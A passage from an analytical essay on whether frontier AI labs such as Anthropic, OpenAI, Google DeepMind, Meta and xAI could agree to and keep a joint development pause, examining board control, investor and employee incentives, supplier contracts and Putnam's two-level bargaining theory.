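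The trust's right to fill most board seats doesn't guarantee it a majority. Shortly before the listing, the blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders and one vacant seat that the trust had yet to fill. The chief executive, Amodei, could break ties, so he would have decided if the trust's three directors had voted for a pause and the other three against. Even with every seat filled, the trust's four directors must all agree to outvote the other three. If each independently had an 80% chance of favouring a pause, all four would favour one only 41% of the time.

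The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. loops found no way for shareholders to do this in the company's earlier charter, and supposed that any such mechanism was in the trust's agreement, which was not public. The blogger thezvi concluded from the preliminary prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees other than the founders have Class E shares, which carry no right to profits and allow votes only on certain matters. According to thezvi, an employee's voting power depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. An engineer who has pledged many shares could therefore have more say than a safety researcher who has pledged few.

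### Who can change Anthropic's safety policy?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) matters more directly than the share classes for decisions about particular models. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. On paper, this makes stopping the default for any model that needs the officer's approval. But the first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders, and an officer who shares the other founders' views is unlikely to block a decision they support.

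The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trust can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, but it cannot veto a change that weakens a pause pledge. Despite the need for board approval, five versions of the policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The first was a complete rewrite, though Anthropic describes many of the later changes as minor.

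Anthropic could also end some pauses without changing the policy. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about interpreting the policy, so a new estimate of a rival's progress could end the pause without a vote by the board or the trust.

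On the day of the listing, Amodei made a broader promise, writing that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If he broke this promise, the trust's main remedy would be to change the directors. According to the Los Angeles Times column, one of the murkier aspects of the arrangement is what would happen if the trustees lost faith in the founders and their board majority tried to intervene.

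Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct alongside shareholders' profits. This gives the directors legal cover for a pause that reduces profits but doesn't oblige them to order one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so members of the public could not use it to challenge a failure to pause.

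### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that its original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through the power to appoint every director. After the restructuring, the foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, but Microsoft's stake did not give it the power to choose directors.

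The foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which elects only four of seven directors. But the foundation and the company had almost the same directors when the restructuring took effect, so the foundation could supervise the company's board only if most of its directors were willing to disagree with decisions they had made as members of that board.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in court. They let it proceed after the company agreed to several conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board,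 not the company's, but can observe the company's board meetings. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These conditions make the committee an obstacle to a dangerous release, but only if it acts. A model that meets the company's thresholds is released unless the committee steps in, so a divided or badly informed committee lets it through. Halting a release also doesn't stop the company from using the model internally. In the earlier example of three groups and three options, a committee with only this power could block release, which was the investors' first choice, but the executives would still get their first choice of internal use. A pledge to stop training would depend more on the chief executive and the company's board.

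### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, a division of Google, and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind's founders sought more independence for years after Google bought the company in 2014, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Hassabis may therefore have been sincere when he spoke in favour of a mutual pause at the World Economic Forum, even though he could not promise that Alphabet would agree.

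Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares that carry ten votes each, and together they held just over half of the company's votes in 2025. Neither has a majority alone, but if they voted together, they could replace the directors, who could then replace Pichai.

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controlling shareholder, with about 61% of the votes in 2025. Meta has independent directors, but he can remove any of them even if every other shareholder objects. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, SpaceX's stock-market listing concentrated power with Musk, while Anthropic plans to spread power among seven founders. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024, CNBC later reported.

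| Lab | Who can order a pause | Who else can stop a release | Who elects the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive or board | Responsible Scaling Officer | The trust elects four of seven; the founders' share normally decides the other three |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or company board | The foundation's safety committee | The foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, unless Alphabet overrules him | Alphabet's chief executive or board | Shareholders, with Page and Brin decisive if they agree |
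| Meta | Zuckerberg or the board | No body independent of his votes | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Musk or SpaceX's board | No body independent of his control | Musk |

Zuckerberg or Musk could order a pause more easily than anyone else in the table, and could end it just as easily. Nobody else in either man's company could make him keep a pledge, so a rival trying to predict whether it will last would have to judge his character and incentives.

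### Five days in November 2023

The legal powers described in the table were not enough at OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's six directors could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and they owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and employees had no vote.

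On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned from the company within hours. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft found out shortly before the public did.

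The board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but it gave few reasons and didn't win over the staff. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

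Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign believable because they could leave together and carry on similar work with Altman. Otherwise, they would have had to find new jobs separately, and each would have had reason to wait and see what the others did. The directors still had the legal right to refuse, but they might have been left in charge of a company with hardly any staff.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft soon got a seat as a non-voting observer. The board's decision to remove Altman had lasted less than five days, although no court overturned it and no shareholder outvoted the directors.

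The episode is imperfect evidence about pauses because the board dismissed a chief executive rather than stopping a model. WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety may have contributed to the loss of trust. But the staff were never asked to choose between a pause and a release, and some who signed the letter might have accepted a pause under Altman.

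An academic paper discussed in Fortune argues that the directors harmed both investors and the mission they were meant to protect. A critic quoted there points out that Altman is still at the company, while the directors who cared about safety have gone. This doesn't prove that every challenge to a chief executive must fail, because the directors might have kept more support if they had explained their reasons or prepared the staff and Microsoft beforehand.

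The type of power they used may also have mattered. Dismissing Altman threatened both the company's leadership and the share sale, whereas holding back one model for two months would have given employees much less reason to leave. The safety committee's power to halt a release might therefore be easier to use than the foundation's seemingly stronger power to replace the board. Anthropic's trust has only power over the board. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Amodei, they would risk the same sort of revolt, led by founders who left OpenAI together in 2020 and hold 50.1% of the ordinary vote.

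### Which labs are most like a single player?

The governance of the five labs gives two reasons to doubt Prediction 5, that labs with the same external incentives behave alike whoever runs them. First, Meta and xAI each depend largely on one man, and in the earlier example a lab's choice changed when its founder's successor took over. Second, where several bodies share power, the decision depends on the rules for combining their views as well as on the views themselves. A lab that releases a model unless someone objects will pause less often than one that waits until someone approves, even if the same people work there.

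Prediction 6, that a lab keeps a pledge its leaders mean to keep, depends on which leaders made the pledge. It is most plausible for Zuckerberg and Musk, though even they need engineers who will carry out their orders. It is less plausible for Hassabis, whose superiors could overrule him. At Anthropic, Amodei can probably keep a pledge as long as the board and most of the other founders support him. In 2023, OpenAI's board could not enforce its decision to remove Sam Altman, although it meant to and had the legal right.

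The single-player model therefore fits xAI and Meta best. It also fits Google DeepMind reasonably well if the forecaster treats Alphabet, rather than the lab or Hassabis, as the player. A forecaster can often treat Anthropic's founders as one player while they agree, and The Straits Times reports that they have stayed united since they started the company. If the founders split over a pause, or the trust's directors opposed them, the forecaster would need to model the disagreeing parties separately.

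On paper, OpenAI fits the single-player model worst, because the foundation, its safety committee and the company's executives have different powers. In 2023 the staff, who had no formal power, forced the reversal of Altman's dismissal. A forecaster who assumed that OpenAI would do what Altman wanted would have been right for most of its recent history but could not have foreseen that dismissal.

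## What do investors, cloud partners and employees stand to gain or lose from a pause?

Investors, cloud partners and employees, with or without a vote, can all pressure a lab's leaders, and a pause would hurt some of these groups far more than others.

The worked example has so far given each lab a single value for D, which measures how bad a disaster is compared with how good winning is. People in and around the same lab could reasonably choose different values. Suppose the leaders keep the original 12, investors choose 2 because a shareholder can't lose more than the price of the share, and the safety staff choose 20. Suppose also that all three groups agree that W and L are both 1 and that the chance of disaster is 10%.

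| Outcome for the lab | Investors (D = 2) | Leaders (D = 12) | Safety staff (D = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.70 | −0.30 | −1.10 |
| Both race | −0.20 | −1.20 | −2.00 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −1.10 | −2.10 | −2.90 |
| Required trust | No level is enough | 75% | 45% |

The investors face a prisoner's dilemma, because they prefer to race even if they are certain that the rival will pause. The leaders and the safety staff face a stag hunt, in which they prefer to pause if they are confident enough that the rival will too, and the staff need much less confidence than the leaders. If everyone thinks the rival is 60% likely to pause, the staff want to pause, while the leaders and investors want to race. An analyst therefore can't tell which game the lab is playing without knowing whose payoffs determine its decision, even if they know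 everything about the market, the rival and the danger.

Even the investors would rather have both labs pause than both race, so they might oppose a voluntary pledge but accept a law that binds every lab.

Some investors would put D higher than 2. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose heavily in a disaster that wrecked the economy but left people alive, so its D might be closer to the leaders'. For extinction, thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so market prices are a poor guide to that risk.

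### Several principals, one decision-maker

Economists use the term common agency for this kind of situation, in which several principals, each with a stake in the result, independently offer rewards to one agent, who then chooses what to do. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed it in *Common Agency* (1986). Their companion paper that year, *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, studied principals who know each other's payoffs and say what they would pay for each possible action. If those offers reflect what the principals really stand to gain, the agent picks the action with the highest total value to the principals and the agent combined.

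For example, suppose the leaders value a pause 2 more than a release, the staff value it 6 more, and the investors value a release 7 more than a pause. The pause has the higher total, 8 against 7. The investors will offer the leaders up to 7 for a release, so the staff have to offer 5 to get the pause, which is less than the 6 it is worth to them. But if the staff are badly organised and can offer only 3, the investors get the release by offering 5, even though the staff value the pause as much as before.

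In a real lab, groups can threaten to withdraw rewards such as capital, computing power, loyalty and hard work. A simpler way to represent this pressure is to assume that leaders give investors' payoffs a weight of λ and staff's payoffs a weight of 1 − λ. Since D is 2 for investors and 20 for staff, the lab's effective D is 20 − 18λ. At a 10% chance of disaster, mutual pause is an equilibrium if the effective D is at least 9, so λ can be at most 0.61. Leaders whose own D is 12 behave as if λ were 0.44.

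Disagreement among a lab's staff and investors is not enough to make the single-player models fail. If λ never changes, the lab still acts as a single player with one value of D, so the models apply to it.

Models that treat a lab as a single player can mispredict its behavior when λ changes. A lab that is 80% sure its rival will keep its pledge will pause when λ is 0.44, because pausing requires 75% trust. If λ rises to 0.50, the required trust rises to 82% and the lab races. A new round of fundraising or the loss of a few senior researchers might raise λ this much, and a rival would see the lab break its pledge even though neither the danger nor the market had changed. Prediction 5, that labs with the same external incentives behave alike, also fails if two labs in the same market have different values of λ.

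The possibility that λ will rise can undermine a pause. If the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that λ will rise above 0.61, the level above which the first lab won't pause, it can't put the chance of that lab pausing above 70%. A rival that needs that chance to be at least 75% will race, even if the first lab's leaders currently intend to pause.

### Investors who have already paid

Investors in Anthropic have a large stake in frequent releases. More than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. After a six-month pause in releases, none of its models would be that new. Customers would probably keep buying the older models until a rival offered something much better, which might not take long. The same article cites the research institute Epoch AI's estimate that freely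 downloadable models are only about four months behind the best commercial ones.

A pause in training might cost investors less than a pause in releases, at least at first. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had. If it stopped training, it could use some of its training chips to serve those customers, and its revenue might rise for a few months. Investors would bear the cost later, when Anthropic had no new model to sell.

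Anthropic has already paused once, delaying the first stage of training a new model for more than a month while it improved its defences against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In its October 2026 prospectus, the company warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

Investors who dislike a pause can refuse to provide more money or sell their shares, which lowers the share price. Refusing money is a weak threat against a company that has plenty. Anthropic's October prospectus showed $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. The total was $131.8 billion at the end of September, and the stock-market listing and a private share sale then raised about $105 billion. A lower share price would still matter because it would make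 the next fundraising more expensive and reduce the value of employees' shares. But investors don't always punish a delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose in November when it put off its next model.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. A rough estimate for Anthropic can start from The Tech Portal's report that it owes $69.8 billion on purchases and leases over twelve months, mostly for computing. Ninety days of that is about $17 billion, roughly its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could pay those bills from its reserves for 90 days even if it earned nothing, and it could keep selling its existing models during a pause in new releases.

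A pause that stopped Anthropic's growth for years would be much more dangerous financially than a short one. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity. Its third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion at an annual rate. If revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would be short by about $35 billion a year before it paid any salaries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup the spending.

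That growth depends on customers, who can leave more easily than Anthropic can leave its suppliers. Many of them pay only for what they use, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), while some of Anthropic's contracts with suppliers last about ten years. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported that the two companies' talk of slowing down had unsettled some start-ups that buy from them. Even if those customers stay, their worry gives sales staff an argument against a pause.

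### Suppliers that are also shareholders and rivals

The October prospectus left the total of Anthropic's computing commitments blank. Tom's Hardware added up the deals that Anthropic named and got $782 billion to $807 billion, which mixes guaranteed minimums with upper limits and estimates. An amended version in November put the total at about $895.4 billion according to The Tech Portal, or $900.9 billion according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint.

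Five of the largest deals show how difficult it would be for Anthropic to save money by pausing.

| Partner | Amount and term | Can Anthropic cancel? | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in five-year leases | Only after a default | Shareholder |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Part of Musk's SpaceX, which builds rival models |
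| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract | Shareholder; owns a rival lab |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract | Shareholder; develops rival models |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver | Shareholder; part-owner of OpenAI |

Anthropic has to make minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses their machines, so it would bear most of the cost of leaving them idle during a pause. The two companies would lose little unless the pause was long enough to threaten Anthropic's ability to pay. They also resell Claude, Anthropic's model, and would lose some of that income if customers left.

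The SpaceXAI deal, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, is easier to end. Anthropic can cancel it with three months' notice, so giving notice at the start of a six-month pause would save roughly three months of fees, or $9 billion. But Musk would get the chips back and could use them to train his own models, so the easiest way to make a pause cheaper might also help a competitor catch up. Musk can also cancel with the same notice, which would take the capacity away from Anthropic.

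Anthropic told investors that the incentives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own, as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported. It also warned that suppliers might restrict its computing power or charge more for it. Google and Amazon have less influence as shareholders than as suppliers, because their shares carry no votes.

Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic could nevertheless weaken the rivalry. At the listing price, each company's stake was worth more than $100 billion, or at least about 7% of Anthropic. In the worked example, suppose that Google's parent owns 10% of a rival lab. If the rival wins, the parent loses 0.9 instead of 1, because its shares gain 0.1. If its own lab wins, it gains 0.9 instead of 1, because those shares lose 0.1. The parent now has less to gain or lose from the race, but a disaster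 is as bad as before, so its required trust falls from 75% to 67.5%.

That is a modest change, and it helps only on Google's side unless Anthropic owns a similar share of Google. It also affects the parent company rather than the people who run its lab, who may care more about beating Anthropic than about the parent's investments.

An investor with equal stakes in both labs would have no reason to care which one won. In the example, that investor would worry only about the disaster and would want both labs to pause, even with a D of 2. Microsoft, which owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, comes closest to this position, though its stakes are far from equal. The result also assumes that one lab gains what the other loses. If faster progress makes both labs more profitable, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, an owner of both might want both to continue.

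### Employees who sign, speak or leave

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. A day later the count had reached 1,224, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

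Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, although it looks like pressure from staff on their managers. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories did not ask their own employers to stop, and they acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone. Investors, leaders and safety staff in the worked example could all have signed it, because all three groups prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. The letter is good evidence that many employees want labs to be able to slow down together, but weak evidence on whether they would push their own lab to keep a pledge when doing so would hurt the lab.

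Signing also carried little risk for people whose employers agreed with them. In 2024, only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter criticising AI companies' secrecy, six of them anonymously. According to The Hill, they complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns outside the companies.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is stronger evidence of conviction because it cost him money. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, or become his to keep, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). Coxon, who had also worked on training models at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he called for more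 coordination between labs and suggested that even a temporary pause on improving models might be necessary.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what competitive pressure might lead it to do later, so his departure is not evidence that Anthropic had broken a promise. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had not given up his whole stake in the industry.

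*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. His reply suggests that the concern was not limited to one unhappy employee. Amodei publicly called for labs to pace development that same month, but he had already signed the July letter, so it is hard to credit Coxon with changing his mind.

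Resignations can make a pause less likely, because the people who worry most about disaster have the most reason to leave. If ten employees have equal influence, five with a D of 30 and five with a D of 10, their average is 20. With a λ of 0.50, the lab's required trust is 82%. If two of the most worried employees leave, the average falls to 17.5 and the required trust rises to 92%. If a third such employee leaves, the lab's effective D falls below 9, and it will race even against a rival that is certain to pause. This calculation assumes that the resignations don't alarm the leaders or the public, although Coxon clearly meant to alarm them by resigning.

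### Why staff pressure may be weak

Employees with shares are partly investors. In the worked example, a safety researcher who gave the investors' payoffs a weight of more than 61% would want to race against a paused rival. Most people who owned Anthropic shares before the listing can't sell them all for up to 180 days, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% on the first day. Until about the middle of May 2027, many employees who warn the public about Anthropic's models risk lowering the value of shares they can't yet sell. After that, they can sell before speaking out. This could change how much pressure the leaders face, even though the date is unrelated to how dangerous any model is.

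Wealth can also make it easier to leave. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares by then. An employee who has sold enough shares to retire has less to fear from a quarrel with management than a recent recruit does.

Replacing a few people may cost a lab very little. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* points out that companies have survived resignations before. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and revenue of about $6.6 million per employee over the previous year. If 100 safety researchers left and replacing them took three months, the loss by that measure would be $165 million, or about 1% of a quarter's revenue. This estimate is crude, since safety researchers don't bring in revenue directly and a few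 people who know how to train the next model could be worth far more than the average employee.

AI could make staff easier to replace. Mint reports that Anthropic's models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. If they can also take over more of the research, leaders will have less to fear from a walkout. For now, a large walkout could still stop a lab from working, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023. But employees who want a pause would have to persuade most of their colleagues to leave with them.

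## Can a lab's leaders deliver a pledge that their own organisation must accept?

A chief executive who agrees with a rival lab to pause must convince the rival that the pause will happen and persuade their own lab's directors, investors and staff to allow it. Heads of government have the same problem when they negotiate treaties. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, and his theory explains how a pledge can fail even when both leaders want to keep it.

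### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam describes each leader as sitting at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with the leader's own party, officials and interest groups. The negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then each side's own people decide whether to accept it. Putnam called this second stage ratification, by which he meant any process that an agreement has to get through at home, whether or not anyone votes. For example, ratification fails if trade unions refuse to cooperate with spending cuts that their government has promised the International Monetary Fund.

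A leader's win-set is the set of agreements that the people at home whose approval is needed would accept in a yes-or-no choice. They can't amend an agreement, because any change would reopen the talks with the other side. An agreement is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, which one capital or the other then rejected for domestic reasons.

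Putnam also distinguished voluntary from involuntary defection. In a voluntary defection, a leader breaks an agreement because he expects to gain, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In an involuntary defection, he wants to keep it but can't get his own side to go along, as when Prime Minister Sato of Japan made President Nixon a promise about textiles that he turned out to be unable to deliver. The single-player models of AI labs include only voluntary defection, so they support prediction 6, that a lab keeps a pledge its leaders mean to keep.

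Outsiders often can't tell whether a leader chose to break a pledge or couldn't get his organisation to accept it. As Putnam pointed out, a leader who has changed his mind has good reason to blame his own side.

### A pause measured in weeks

Suppose two labs are negotiating the length of a joint pause. The first lab's staff insist on at least 4 weeks, which they think they need to improve its safeguards, and its investors will accept at most 8. The second lab's people will accept anything from 6 to 12 weeks. The labs can therefore agree on 6 to 8 weeks.

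The first lab then goes public, and its new investors will accept no more than 5 weeks. No agreement remains, even though neither chief executive has changed their mind and both may still think 7 weeks is ideal.

| Investors' limit at the first lab | First lab accepts | Rival accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 4 to 8 weeks | 6 to 12 weeks | 6 to 8 weeks |
| 6.5 weeks | 4 to 6.5 weeks | 6 to 12 weeks | 6 to 6.5 weeks |
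| 5 weeks | 4 to 5 weeks | 6 to 12 weeks | Nothing |

If the labs had agreed before the listing to pause for 7 weeks, the first lab might have gone back to work after 5. An analyst who treated that lab as a single player would wrongly suspect its chief executive of lying or changing his mind.

With a smaller drop in the investors' limit, from 8 weeks to 6.5, the labs can still agree, but only on a pause of 6 to 6.5 weeks. If they split the difference in both cases, the pause shortens from 7 weeks to 6.25. A chief executive who wanted a short pause all along therefore benefits from his investors' lower limit.

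Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, explained this advantage in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), arguing that a negotiator who visibly cannot give way can be in a stronger position than one who is free to compromise. During the Panama Canal treaty talks, for example, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to approve the result. But Schelling also warned that a negotiator constrained in this way may be unable to offer anything the other side can accept, as happens when the investors' limit falls to 5 weeks.

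Negotiators can gain leverage when their own side limits what they can agree to, so they are tempted to exaggerate those limits. If the first lab claims that its investors won't accept a pause longer than 6 weeks, and the rival claims that its staff won't accept one shorter than 7, the talks may collapse even though everybody would have accepted any length from 6 to 8 weeks.

On this reasoning, total control of a company both helps and hurts a leader who wants to negotiate a pause. Rivals can be fairly sure that Zuckerberg or Musk could deliver whatever he promised. However, neither man could credibly say that his shareholders would forbid a longer pause, so rivals could press him to accept one.

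### How outsiders can make a pause acceptable inside

Putnam drew most of his theory from a 1978 summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to an economic stimulus worth 1% of its national product, the United States agreed to stop controlling oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth. The three governments kept nearly all of these promises.

Putnam found that a minority in each government already wanted the policy that the foreigners were demanding, but had been too weak to get it. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant in public and "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus that he privately favoured. Putnam argued that neither the minority nor the foreign pressure would have succeeded alone. He admitted that it is hard to prove the minority would have kept losing without foreign pressure, since we can't observe what would have happened without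 the 1978 summit.

*Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a later collection of case studies, explored the theory in a wider range of negotiations. The scholars quoted by its publisher, UC Press, thought it succeeded, but publishers usually select favourable comments.

A rival's pledge could help a lab's cautious insiders, as the Bonn summit helped insiders in Schmidt's government. Suppose the first lab's investors will accept a pause of at most 5 weeks because they doubt that the rival would stop. If the rival stops first and lets outsiders check, the investors might accept 7 weeks, and a pause of 6 or 7 weeks becomes possible again. Putnam used the term "reverberation" for pressure from abroad that shifts opinion at home. Such pressure can also backfire, especially if people at home see its source as an enemy.

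Anthropic already tries to produce something like reverberation through recruitment. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but worries that some recruits name a practice just to show they fit in, which would give rivals the wrong impression of what attracts staff.

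A side payment, a benefit offered in return for acceptance, can also widen a win-set. Jimmy Carter's White House offered wavering senators inducements such as public works projects to win their votes for the Panama Canal treaty. A cloud supplier might agree to waive its minimum charges while an AI lab's machines stood idle. If that raised the longest pause investors would accept from five weeks to six, a six-week pause would become possible. Spending the same amount on safety research would please the staff but would not make the longer pause possible, because the investors were the obstacle. Putnam advised judging a concession by how much it improves the chance of ratification, rather than by its total value to the other side.

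Division inside an organisation can make agreement easier, as an example adapted from Putnam shows. Suppose 45% of the people with influence in a lab would pause training but would rather do nothing than pause releases. Another 45% would pause releases but would rather do nothing than pause training. The remaining 10% would accept either. A 55% majority would then support each kind of pause over doing nothing, so a rival could get whichever it preferred. If 90% held the first view, the lab would be more united, but the rival could get only a training pause.

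The law can make any joint pause unacceptable to a lab's directors, whatever its staff and investors want. Under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, a court might treat an agreement between labs to slow down as a conspiracy to restrict output or innovation. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that the existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Before September, Felstead (2026) had already noted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competition law might prevent the verified joint pause Anthropic was then discussing. If the directors refuse to sign anything their lawyers consider illegal, the lab's win-set is empty. A government waiver would restore the range of 6 to 8 weeks even if nobody's views on AI changed.

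### The September calls to slow down

The leaders of several labs called for a slowdown within a week of each other in September 2026, and their calls give some idea of how well Putnam's theory fits labs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was the first. He argued in a post on 6 September, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, that no lab could align and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling them at top speed for much longer. He wanted companies to be "coordinating to slow down future development as needed".

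Later that week, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps with several other labs, but that some of those labs might not agree. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) attributes this account to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk replied "Dario is right" about an hour later, and that Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct, although the details needed working through.

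Nine hours is very little time to consult investors, directors and staff about a costly promise. The four men could endorse the idea so quickly because they hadn't settled on a speed, a length or a starting date. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed "variations" of Amodei's proposal. Their replies are evidence that the leaders broadly agreed, but almost no evidence of what their organisations would accept.

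Altman was already open to slowing AI development before Amodei's essay appeared. In July he had told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported, and he had also raised the subject with White House officials. The essay may have helped him as the Bonn summit helped Schmidt. Pachocki and some other OpenAI staff already wanted labs to coordinate, and a public promise from the company's closest rival let them answer colleagues who feared falling behind. This is conjecture, because it assumes that someone influential at OpenAI had been resisting.

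Some investors publicly supported Amodei. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital had co-led Anthropic's latest funding round, posted: "Anthropic will IPO. The market knows how to price risk." Hindustan Times reported speculation that the banks selling the shares might lower the price or postpone the sale, but the listing went ahead in November.

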